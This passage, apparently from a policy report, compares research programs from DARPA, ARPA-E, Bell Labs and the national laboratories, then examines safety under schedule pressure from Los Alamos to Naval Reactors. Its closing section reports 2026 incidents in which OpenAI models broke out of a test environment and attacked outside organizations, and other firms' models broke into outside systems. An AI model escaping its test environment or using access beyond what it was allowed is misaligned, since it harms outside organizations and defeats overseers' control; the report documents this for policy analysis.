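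If an agency funds 1,000 projects and 2 percent become famous successes, it has 20 success stories, enough for a book. An agency with as many projects but half the success rate would have 10, and a book about it would read much the same. Such stories are therefore weak evidence of an agency's success rate, or of what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

From 1978 DARPA funded university research on designing very complex chips. It let researchers publish freely and paid for a service that manufactured their experimental designs within 4 to 10 weeks. Funding reached $93 million in 1982, and the work led to RISC processors and to Sun Microsystems, a maker of powerful desktop computers. DARPA also gave universities money to buy computers, and these purchases made up 80 percent of Sun's sales in its first year, so the government was effectively Sun's first customer as well.

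In 1980 another part of the Pentagon started a program to move commercial chip technology into weapons. It restricted publication, required direct military relevance and spent more than $900 million over the decade, but few new chips reached military systems. Management style explained only part of the difference. Research could not fix the slow purchasing process, which kept the electronics in weapons behind the commercial market.

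### What the ARPA-E data show

The best measurements come from ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency that copies much of DARPA's approach. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analyzed its internal records, and the National Academies used their results.

ARPA-E asks outside experts to score proposals, but its program directors don't have to follow the scores. If the agency had simply taken the highest scores until the money ran out, 49 percent of the projects it chose would not have been funded. Between proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to pick the one that reviewers disagreed about. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found no significant loss in short-term performance from choosing low-scoring projects. That suggests the discretion did little harm, but it doesn't show that it helped.

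Directors used their power to end projects much less often than the agency's reputation suggests. Only 25 of 440 completed projects, or about 6 percent, ended early. Directors adjusted projects far more often. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the average project gained half a year and $0.2 million, on a typical award of $2.3 million.

Each quarter, directors rated projects green, yellow or red. A red project had a 34 percent chance of a better rating the next quarter, so ending projects at their first red rating would have stopped many that were about to improve. The power to terminate projects may still have motivated researchers who never faced termination, but the data cannot show whether it did.

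Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that directors reacted more to bad performance than to good. Projects that had their time or funding cut produced fewer short-term results than others that ended up a similar size. The directors may have correctly identified the weak projects, or the cuts may have reduced the projects' results.

Program directors' short terms seem to have done little damage. About 70 percent of projects changed director at least once, and those projects were no more likely than the others to end early or finish badly.

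This evidence all covers the agency's first few years, and none of it comes from an experiment. Energy technologies can take decades to reach the market, so early counts of patents and papers may miss what matters. Goldstein, Kearney, Fuchs and the economist Pierre Azoulay think the model suits practical research on young technologies with much room to improve, in fields where existing funders leave gaps. It is less suited to steady improvements to a mature product.

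### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA's managers had less success when they tried to produce machine intelligence on a schedule. In the early 1980s Japan had a national program to build a new generation of intelligent computers, and Americans feared losing the computer industry the way they were losing car sales. Robert Kahn, by then head of the computing office, proposed a response that combined research on chips, parallel computers and AI software.

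According to the Good Science Project, Kahn thought it was foolish to promise specific applications for such uncertain research. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to promise them and sold the plan to Washington. The Strategic Computing Initiative would deliver a robotic vehicle for the Army, an assistant that responded to a fighter pilot's spoken commands, and software to help naval commanders manage a battle. It also aimed to run AI programs a thousand times faster, which over ten years would mean doubling their speed every year.

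DARPA's Strategic Computing program scheduled breakthroughs on a timeline, and almost half the money went to industry. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on it, according to a summary of Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the main history. The program did not achieve machine intelligence. Some of its parallel computers worked well, but many of the designs failed commercially. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature.

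The plan's structure made this worse. With parallel approaches only one method has to work, but an application that depends on several new technologies needs all of them to work. If it depends on three, each with an independent 50 percent chance of working, the chance of success is 12.5 percent. The robotic vehicle needed better vision software and much faster computers, and neither was much use to it without the other.

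Some AI researchers later called the 1980s "years of distraction" because demonstrations had committed them to overly specific promises. Meanwhile, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no money. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen wonders what might have happened if the program had funded networks instead of AI. But nobody could have known in 1983 that networks were the better investment, and DARPA had already paid for much of the research that the Web would later depend on.

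The initiative is only a limited warning about directed AI programs, because its managers were trying to schedule discoveries that nobody knew how to make, with computers that were far too slow. A program that began when the basic methods already worked, as Apollo did, would have better odds.

### The copies in 2026

ARPA-E is still running, but with less money. Congress gave it about $350 million for 2026, down from $460 million, after the White House had proposed $200 million (Almeida, 2026, *ARPA-E Survives Proposed 57% Cut but Loses $110M in Energy Research Funding*). CATF's *Continued uncertainty* (2026) reports that some of ARPA-E's existing awards are on a list of grants that the Energy Department plans to retain or modify.

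Because of this insecurity, ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of each project in its first year in case Congress provides nothing the next, whereas DARPA can support a technology for decades. ARPA-E also has no ready buyer for its results, as DARPA has in the armed forces. Its supporters point to successful companies that it funded early, such as the battery maker Sila and other firms named by the AAU (2026), an association of research universities, but a list of successes has the same bias as DARPA's famous stories. A new review by the National Academies may recommend whether to continue the agency or close it.

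The other well-known copies of DARPA are younger. Germany founded SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough innovation, in 2019, and later passed a law to free it from some of the ministries' controls. The United States created ARPA-H for health in 2022. The plan for the agency that White House science adviser Eric Lander presented in 2021 included limited terms and the freedom to start and stop projects at any time, according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began work in 2023.

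In 2017, eight years after ARPA-E's first awards, the National Academies thought it was too early to expect the agency to have met its goals. By that standard, all three newer agencies are still too young to judge. ARIA is also a test of how much a customer matters, because the British government deliberately set it up without a client department.

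## Standing laboratories: Bell Labs and the national laboratories

A standing laboratory, unlike DARPA, keeps the same scientists for decades and gives them new problems as they solve the old ones. The most admired example is AT&T's Bell Labs. The US government has its own, the national laboratories, several of which grew out of the Manhattan Project.

### How Bell Labs worked

AT&T controlled nearly every stage of the telephone business. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), its operating companies owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of its local ones in 1956. They bought their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which based its products on research from Bell Labs. Together these companies made up the Bell System.

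AT&T could pass its research costs on to callers because of how regulators set its prices. In simplified form, they used this rule:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

If regulators accepted research as an operating cost, AT&T could spend an extra $1 million on research and collect it from callers. A company with competitors would have had to take that money out of profits and hope the research earned it back. AT&T's shareholders still carried some risk, because regulators could reject costs and were slow to adjust prices, but much less than they would have if AT&T had faced competition.

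The researchers also had a single enormous system to improve. A slightly better amplifier could save money on millions of lines, and AT&T expected to run the network for decades, so it could wait for slow research to pay off. When it founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would matter for telephones, so the first head of research included magnetism, metallurgy, physiology and psychology in the program. By 1950 Bell Labs had 6,000 employees. A third of them were professional scientists and engineers, about 1 percent of all those in the United States.

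Much of this work went unused. A federal investigation in 1934 found that the Bell System owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions.

### The transistor

Telephone networks amplified signals with vacuum tubes, which were bulky and burned out, and connected calls with mechanical switches. Bell Labs hoped to replace both with semiconductors, materials such as germanium and silicon that conduct electricity only under certain conditions. In 1945 it set up a group of theorists, experimental physicists, chemists and electronics engineers to study them. The work went from research to outside sales in four steps:

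1. In December 1947 John Bardeen, a theorist, and Walter Brattain, an experimenter, made a piece of germanium amplify a signal. This was the first transistor.
2. Their colleague William Shockley devised a sturdier version, and chemists and metallurgists at Bell Labs learned to grow the very pure crystals it needed.
3. Jack Morton led the effort to produce transistors in quantity, and Western Electric made them at a plant in Allentown, Pennsylvania. One corporation owned both the laboratory and the factory, so nobody had to negotiate a license or find a buyer.
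4. In 1952 AT&T offered licenses to other companies on standard terms.

AT&T had a strong reason to be generous. In 1949 the government had sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company, and managers did not want to draw attention to AT&T's market power by charging high prices. Some engineers also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements, according to *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021).

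In April 1952, over 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how transistors worked and how to manufacture them. More than 30 companies then bought licenses, each paying $25,000 in advance against future royalties. Sony, then a struggling young company, took a license in 1953 and used it to make a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

Nagler and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often later patents cited Bell's transistor patents. They compared 72 of the transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and field that had been cited equally often before 1952. After the licensing began, the transistor patents received about 135 percent more citations a year than the comparison patents. In the earlier paper, Watzinger and colleagues defined transistor patents more broadly and found 52 percent, so the exact size of the effect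 is uncertain. A fair comparison is also hard to find for an invention as important as the transistor, and the licensing may have brought forward some inventions that would have happened anyway.

Citations did not rise further when AT&T had to drop its royalties in 1956. The three economists conclude that access and training mattered more than price. But the royalty had already fallen to 2 percent of the selling price, so removing it was only a small price cut.

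### The 1956 decree

The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric. The Defense Department had lobbied hard for this because it relied on Bell Labs, and the Secretary of Defense wrote that a split would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In return, AT&T had to stay out of other industries and license all its existing patents for free to almost anyone who asked. The decree opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents. More than half of them were mainly useful outside telecommunications.

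Watzinger and colleagues matched 4,533 of the Bell patents, all published before the lawsuit, with about 70,000 others by year, field and earlier citations. Relative to the matched patents, other companies' citations to the Bell patents rose 17 percent in the first five years. Most of the increase came from individual inventors and young, small companies. This group cited each Bell patent 0.058 times a year, 32 percent more than the roughly 0.044 times it would have without the decree. The increase for everyone else was 6 percent.

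There was no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Outsiders could now use Bell's patents to make telephones, but Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. The journal version of the study, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), also reports a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

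AT&T's own research shifted toward telecommunications but suffered little from the loss of patent income, probably because telephone customers were still paying for the research. A company that depends on income from its inventions might react very differently to the same order.

### The 1984 breakup

The government sued again in 1974, with much the same complaint. This time it won a real separation, which the two sides announced in January 1982 and completed on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept Bell Labs, Western Electric and the long-distance business, and gave up the local telephone companies. The local companies could now buy equipment from other suppliers, and Western Electric's share of their equipment fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

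*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patenting in fields where Bell had been active with patenting in similar fields where it had not. After the breakup was announced, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields (95 percent confidence interval: 7 to 31 percent). Leaving out software and data patents, for which the law and regulations were also changing, lowers the estimate only to 16 percent. Bell's own patenting fell by 24 percent, but its number of important patents did not fall, even though many people had feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs.

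The monopoly had also held some inventions back. In 1934 a Bell Labs engineer, Clarence Hickman, built an answering machine. AT&T's managers kept it secret because they thought people would make fewer calls if someone might record them.

The study stops in 1990, which makes the breakup look somewhat better than it should. AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs in 1996 as part of a new company, Lucent, which cut it back severely after the telecommunications crash of 2001. Other companies were also retreating from science. The economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found that company scientists in a range of industries published less between 1980 and 2007. They linked this to globalization and to companies focusing on fewer lines of business. The breakup therefore explains at most part of the decline of Bell Labs, but it did remove the arrangement that had protected the laboratory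 from the pressures other companies faced.

### Are AI companies the new Bell Labs?

Google comes closest to Bell Labs. Its search and advertising business paid for years of AI research, including the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Google published the design, and competitors used it to build products that now threaten Google's main business. AT&T didn't face that risk when it taught 40 companies to make transistors, because none of them could take its telephone customers.

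OpenAI and Anthropic are further from the Bell model. No regulator guarantees that they will recover their costs, and they need investors who expect a return. They have good reason to keep their methods secret and to favor research that will help the next product. Competition probably makes them faster, as it did telecommunications companies after 1984, but it also makes a ten-year project with no obvious product harder to justify.

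A government that gave one AGI project a monopoly could let it pursue long-term research, as Bell did, but would also remove the rivals who might try ideas the project had rejected. Bell's history suggests that such a project would share its technology mainly under legal pressure. Sharing AI could also be dangerous, because a capable model is much easier to misuse than a transistor.

### The national laboratories

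The new Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's main laboratories in 1947, and the Department of Energy later inherited them. The department now has 17 national laboratories. The government owns the sites and equipment, but at all but one, a university, company or nonprofit employs the staff and runs the laboratory under contract. The government pays the contractor's costs and usually a fee.

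Under this arrangement, laboratories can hire and pay people outside the ordinary civil service rules. The government can also replace the management without losing the scientists. The University of California had run Los Alamos alone since 1943. In 2006, after years of complaints about security and safety there, a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over, and most of the staff stayed.

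AT&T managed one of the national laboratories, Sandia, from 1949 to 1993 and charged no fee. Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. AT&T took the job at President Truman's request, in the same year that the government sued the company.

The government also created a rival for Los Alamos. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence thought Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb and pressed for a second weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Los Alamos exploded the first two-stage hydrogen bomb two months later, so the rivalry cannot have contributed much to it. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, but it later designed a warhead light enough for the Navy's submarine missiles. The second laboratory also gave the government experts who could check Los Alamos's designs, a check that became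 more valuable once the United States stopped test explosions in 1992.

Permanent laboratories can maintain skills and equipment that no short project would pay for. Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, started a public collection of protein structures in the 1970s. Half a century later, Google's AI researchers used it to train AlphaFold, a Nobel Prize-winning system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

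But a permanent laboratory needs new work after it finishes its original task. In the 1980s the Department of Energy was an early backer of the Human Genome Project, which critics mocked as work for unemployed bomb makers. The project turned out to be a good idea, so searching for a new mission is not always wasteful. However, laboratories rarely close when the search fails, because they employ thousands of voters. In 1995 a task force led by Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, proposed moving most of Livermore's nuclear weapons work elsewhere, but President Clinton decided to keep all three weapons laboratories. The system is also a permanent expense. The department's Office of Science, which funds many of the laboratories, has a budget of around $8 billion a year.

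### The Genesis Mission

The national laboratories' newest mission is to use AI to speed up science. President Trump signed an order creating this program, the Genesis Mission, on November 24, 2025. Its goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which would take growth of about 7 percent a year. All 17 laboratories are involved. According to slides from the Department of Energy, a shared platform will connect their supercomputers, data and instruments, so that researchers can train AI models and have AI agents plan and run experiments.

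In February 2026 the Department of Energy chose 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission. *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) includes making decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster and digitizing eight decades of nuclear research. The department received more than 5,000 proposals, which the mission's director, Darío Gil, called a department record in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

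In July the Department of Energy selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Small teams get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI improves their research. If it does, they can compete for $6 million to $15 million over three years. In October the department added 12 of these larger awards, worth $159 million in total, and brought the number of projects to 297.

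The amount of funding is harder to determine. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, notes that the President's order committed no money and that the first $320 million in awards included some programs opened in 2024. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, reported that by July officials were describing a $5 billion effort across several agencies. The Department of Energy (2026) also announced over $800 million in commitments from partners, but that total combines cash with computing credits, access to AI models and staff expertise, which are difficult to value.

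The Genesis Mission applies AI to scientific problems rather than trying to build AGI. The Department of Energy now calls its goal "Super Intelligence" for science, but the projects in its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) are practical applications, such as simulating a fusion device, designing enzymes and running particle accelerators. The nearest thing to general AI development is a $30 million award to Argonne National Laboratory for self-improving scientific models. Companies have invested over $100 billion in new data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed agreements to work with the program, so the government is using the industry's models rather than competing with them.

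The main criticism is that the program tries to do too much. The President's order compares it to the Manhattan Project, but the think tank IFP objects that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while this program has 26 challenges. Many of them came from research already under way at the laboratories. IFP wants the department to choose a handful with measurable results, but warns that members of Congress may oppose a program that leaves out the laboratory in their state.

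A program can succeed with many goals, as the OSRD did with dozens. But Vannevar Bush could rank projects by whether they would help win the war, and Genesis has no test that clear. When Congress asked Gil how to judge success, he named computing capacity, the amount of usable data, model ability and how many scientists adopt the models. All four could rise sharply without doubling scientific productivity.

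The program's future depends on Congress. Gil told Axios in June that it needs more research money and its own law to last. The White House has asked for $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new AI and quantum office that would support the program, but by summer the House had signaled that it would not provide the money. In November, a year after the launch, Gil disputed reports that his office had diverted money from other research to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If Congress provides no new money, the obvious source of funds would be older research at the laboratories.

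## Safety under schedule pressure

A permanent laboratory can usually postpone an experiment until it is safe, but the managers of a crash program have a deadline, which affects the risks they notice and the ones they accept.

### How haste becomes danger

Skipping a test saves time and usually does no harm. Suppose a test takes two weeks and has a 1 percent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill someone. A manager who skips it saves two weeks, and 99 times out of 100 no one dies as a result. But if managers across a project skip 50 such tests, the chance of at least one fatal accident is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. Each test skipped without harm also makes the next one look less necessary.

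Middle managers can keep safety warnings from reaching senior officials. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Managers at the company and at NASA's rocket center overruled them, and the senior officials in charge of the launch never heard about the argument. Managers who judge risks are often also responsible for the schedule, so passing on a warning means asking for a delay that may count against them.

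### Los Alamos

In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether a fission bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. If a bomb heated the air so much that fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would not produce enough heat or pressure to ignite the atmosphere. But according to Physics Today, there was no experimental proof, because nobody had measured how readily the nuclei fuse. In a 1991 interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Edward Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who showed that ignition was "incredibly impossible". By the July 1945 test, the physicists considered the question closed, and Inside Science's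 *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes Enrico Fermi's bets on the end of the world as a joke.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the analysis in 1946, a year after the test. It compares two rates:

safety factor = energy the hot air loses per second / energy fusion releases per second

If the safety factor is above 1, the burning dies out. The three assumed that nitrogen fuses far more easily than seemed likely, and still found that the energy lost was always greater than the energy produced. The lowest safety factor was about 1.6, at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, around a thousand times hotter than a fission bomb. Reaching that temperature would take a far larger bomb than anyone was planning, and another form of energy loss would then widen the margin. They still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was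 complicated and had little experimental support.

The answer was right, but everyone who checked it worked on the bomb, and the report stayed secret until 1979. In 1954, physicists at the same laboratory miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini. They expected about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had treated one form of lithium as inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

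The laboratory's fatal accidents came from simpler work. On the night of August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone, against the rules, stacking metal bricks by hand around a plutonium core. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the core, and he was trying to bring it close to a chain reaction without starting one. He dropped a brick on top, received a massive dose of radiation and died 25 days later.

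Nine months later, Louis Slotin was lowering a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over the same core while colleagues watched. The normal procedure used spacers to hold the beryllium off the core, but Slotin used a screwdriver. It slipped, and he died of radiation exposure nine days later. The other seven people in the room survived. Los Alamos then banned performing such experiments by hand and moved the operators a quarter of a mile away.

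Both accidents happened after Japan announced its surrender, so a wartime deadline was at most an indirect cause. Staff at Los Alamos had got used to working by hand during the war, when it was a quick way to get measurements, and they continued after the urgency had passed.

### Mayak

At the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, the Soviet government imposed much larger risks, mostly on people who had no say. When parts of the first reactor corroded in early 1949, the country had no spare uranium to refill it. Workers pulled out the radioactive fuel and sorted it by hand for reuse, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, joined them.

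Between 1949 and 1956, operators of the Soviet Union's Mayak plutonium plant released about 76 million cubic meters of radioactive liquid into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. Most of the radioactivity entered the river in 1950 and 1951. Storing the waste would have required building more tanks or making plutonium more slowly. About 28,000 people lived along the river, and officials eventually moved around 7,500 of them. Later studies found that leukemia and other cancers were more common among villagers who had received higher doses.

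Mayak also stored its most radioactive waste in buried tanks, which needed constant cooling. In September 1957 the cooling on one tank failed. The tank's instruments were faulty and the radiation made them hard to repair, so nobody realized how hot the waste was getting. The liquid evaporated, and the dry salts exploded with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT. Fallout covered a strip about 300 kilometers long. Officials evacuated over 10,000 people, but most had to wait eight months or more. The government did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

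By 1957, eight years had passed since the first Soviet bomb test, so the race to that test cannot explain why nobody fixed the tank. A crash program can leave behind equipment that needs careful maintenance for decades, while attention and money go to the next goal.

### Apollo 1

On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their spacecraft, about a month before they were due to fly. In space the cabin would hold pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, but for this test technicians filled it with pure oxygen at slightly above normal pressure. Many materials that burn slowly in air burn violently in those conditions, and the cabin contained nylon netting, foam pads and large amounts of Velcro.

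The inner hatch opened inward, so pressure in the cabin held it shut. The crew needed at least 90 seconds to get out under ideal conditions, but the cabin burst from the heat and pressure about 15 seconds after the first report of fire.

NASA had chosen pure oxygen because a mixture with nitrogen would have needed heavier and more complex equipment. The earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had used pure oxygen without a fire. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige, an executive at the contractor General Electric, warned Joseph Shea, NASA's spacecraft manager, that the first fire in a spacecraft might well be fatal. Shea answered that NASA thought it had enough margin to keep a fire from starting, but would have problems if one did. Shea was also responsible for getting the spacecraft ready on time.

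This overlap existed higher up too. According to NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board*, the Apollo program director had authority over schedules and budgets as well as standards for reliability and quality. That part of the report covers only the formal organization, not how people actually worked together.

The board never proved what started the fire, but thought it was probably an electrical spark near Grissom's couch. It blamed the sealed oxygen cabin, the flammable material, vulnerable wiring and plumbing, and the lack of a quick way out. NASA had not classified the test as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it, so no emergency crew was standing by. North American Aviation had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished.

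After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA replaced the hatch with one that opened outward in seconds. It filled the cabin on the launch pad with 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen, removed most of the flammable material, protected the wiring, and burned full-size models of the cabin to test the changes. Congress also created an outside safety panel. The next crew did not fly until October 1968, but NASA still met the deadline for the Moon landing. NASA had time for these changes partly because the Saturn V and the lunar module were not ready either.

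### Naval Reactors

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program also had a Soviet rival and an impatient leader, but its safety record is far better. Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, ran the program from the late 1940s until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could approve his own requests.

Rickover's office, Naval Reactors, was responsible for a reactor's design, the training of its crew and its operation at sea, so it could not blame another organization if a reactor was hard to run safely. Rickover personally interviewed every officer who wanted to serve on a nuclear ship. Those he accepted spent about six months in classrooms and another six operating a reactor on land.

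Westinghouse and General Electric designed the reactors under contract, but engineers at headquarters reviewed their technical decisions and could overrule them. Rickover also kept representatives at the laboratories and shipyards who wrote to him directly about problems. The captains of nuclear ships had to do the same, which kept middle managers from filtering bad news.

This system did not always slow the work. Rickover built the first submarine reactor and its land-based prototype at nearly the same time, a form of concurrency, and the submarine *Nautilus* went to sea in January 1955. But Rickover did not put the schedule ahead of safety. In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst during one of the submarine's dockside tests. Investigators found that the shipyard had used a weaker type of pipe than the design required, and its records did not show where else it had done so. Rickover had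 workers tear out and replace all the suspect pipe.

He also had an unusually strong reason to care about faults that might appear years later, because he expected to still be in charge when they did. Today the director serves eight years, much longer than most senior officers stay in one job.

The Navy reports that in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation it has never had a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Two American nuclear submarines have sunk, and others have leaked small amounts of radioactive water. The record depends heavily on the program's own monitoring, much of which is secret, but a reactor accident that killed several people would have been hard to hide for decades.

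Other programs with similar technology had worse safety records. In January 1961 a small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded after an operator pulled its central control rod out too far, killing all three men present. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents, including one on the submarine K-19 that year. These comparisons suggest management mattered, although the reactors also differed.

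### Thresher and SUBSAFE

Naval Reactors controlled the reactor but not the rest of the submarine. On April 10, 1963 USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought the likely sequence was:

1. A pipe joint failed in the engine room and seawater sprayed in.
2. The water shorted out electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down automatically.
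3. Without power, the submarine could not drive itself to the surface.
4. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice blocked the air lines.
5. The submarine sank until the pressure crushed it.

Some analysts think the electrical failure came first, but the shipyard had left a known problem unresolved. During *Thresher*'s last overhaul, it checked 145 pipe joints with a new ultrasonic method and found about 14 percent of them substandard. The submarine had about 3,000 such joints, so the same rate would mean roughly 420 substandard ones. The yard did not check the rest. Doing so would have kept the submarine in port longer.

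Naval Reactors' rules may also have contributed. After an automatic shutdown, operators had to cut off steam that could have turned the propeller for a little longer. Rickover's office later changed the procedure to restore power faster.

The Navy responded with a set of rules called SUBSAFE. They cover the hull, the pipes exposed to the sea and the equipment a crew needs to recover from flooding. For each critical part, the builder must keep documents showing what it is made of, who worked on it and how it performed in tests. If someone later opens a certified joint, it must be recertified. The manager responsible for schedule and cost cannot waive a technical requirement alone, because separate engineering and safety offices must also agree.

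Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. This comparison overstates the effect of the SUBSAFE rules because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats. Only three of those losses came between the end of the Second World War and SUBSAFE, and one was caused by a fire and another by a collision, which the rules do not address.

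The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 compared NASA unfavorably with both Navy programs. Foam had struck Columbia's wing during launch, and engineers asked for photographs of the damage but never got them. Managers were trying to finish a stage of the space station by February 19, 2004, and NASA had sent them a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. In the Navy programs, engineers with independent authority could hold up the work. Naval Reactors had also trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of NASA's Challenger accident.

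Naval Reactors may be difficult to copy. It depended for three decades on one man, Rickover, who bullied subordinates, cultivated allies in Congress to avoid retirement and accepted gifts from a major contractor. During a long test of the prototype reactor in 1953, engineers advised stopping because equipment was deteriorating. Rickover kept the reactor running and took responsibility. The test succeeded, but someone with the same power and worse judgment could have caused a disaster. Rickover was also hostile to rival designs, and critics think this kept the Navy from exploring smaller and faster submarines.

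The technology also helped, because after an early trial of a sodium-cooled reactor, the Navy settled on water-cooled reactors and spent decades refining them for one purpose. AI developers change their methods constantly and sell models for almost any use, so they may learn little from one model that applies to the next. They would find independent engineers and direct reporting of faults easier to adopt than Rickover's safety margins, since nobody knows how to calculate a comparable margin for an AI model.

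### The pace of AI development

In 2026 OpenAI had a failure much like the one before the Apollo fire. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees wrote to top executives about poor monitoring of new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and the employees said the company added no safeguards. Months later OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organizations. According to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), OpenAI had also missed several early signs. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports of problems.

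OpenAI has since published a series of incidents involving its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It rated two of the four incidents it added in October "critical", but took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Google, Meta and Anthropic have also reported models breaking into outside systems. A company that looks harder will find more incidents, so the counts don't reliably show which company is the most dangerous.

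The incidents have led to some delays. In September, OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced model and canceled the release of another, according to the Chinese news report *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (凤凰网, 2026).

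On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from improving models' abilities to alignment and other safety work.

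The delay may slow AI progress very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build better ones. The forecasting group estimates from its model that keeping this wait throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These forecasts are uncertain and leave out what the safety staff might achieve in the extra time.

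A company that sets its own pace is judging risks that affect its own income. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that AI companies should not have this power, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company announced the delay 11 days after raising $81 billion in the largest stock market debut ever.

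In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a law that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. These evaluators would resemble the representatives Rickover placed in shipyards, but Rickover's representatives reported to someone who could stop the work.

### One state project and the race

A single government project could remove the commercial pressure. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Amodei's essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A company that stops for six months to fix a problem could fall behind its American rivals, while a national project with no domestic competitor could take that time and might still be ahead of China. However,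 the AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require companies to slow down without merging them.

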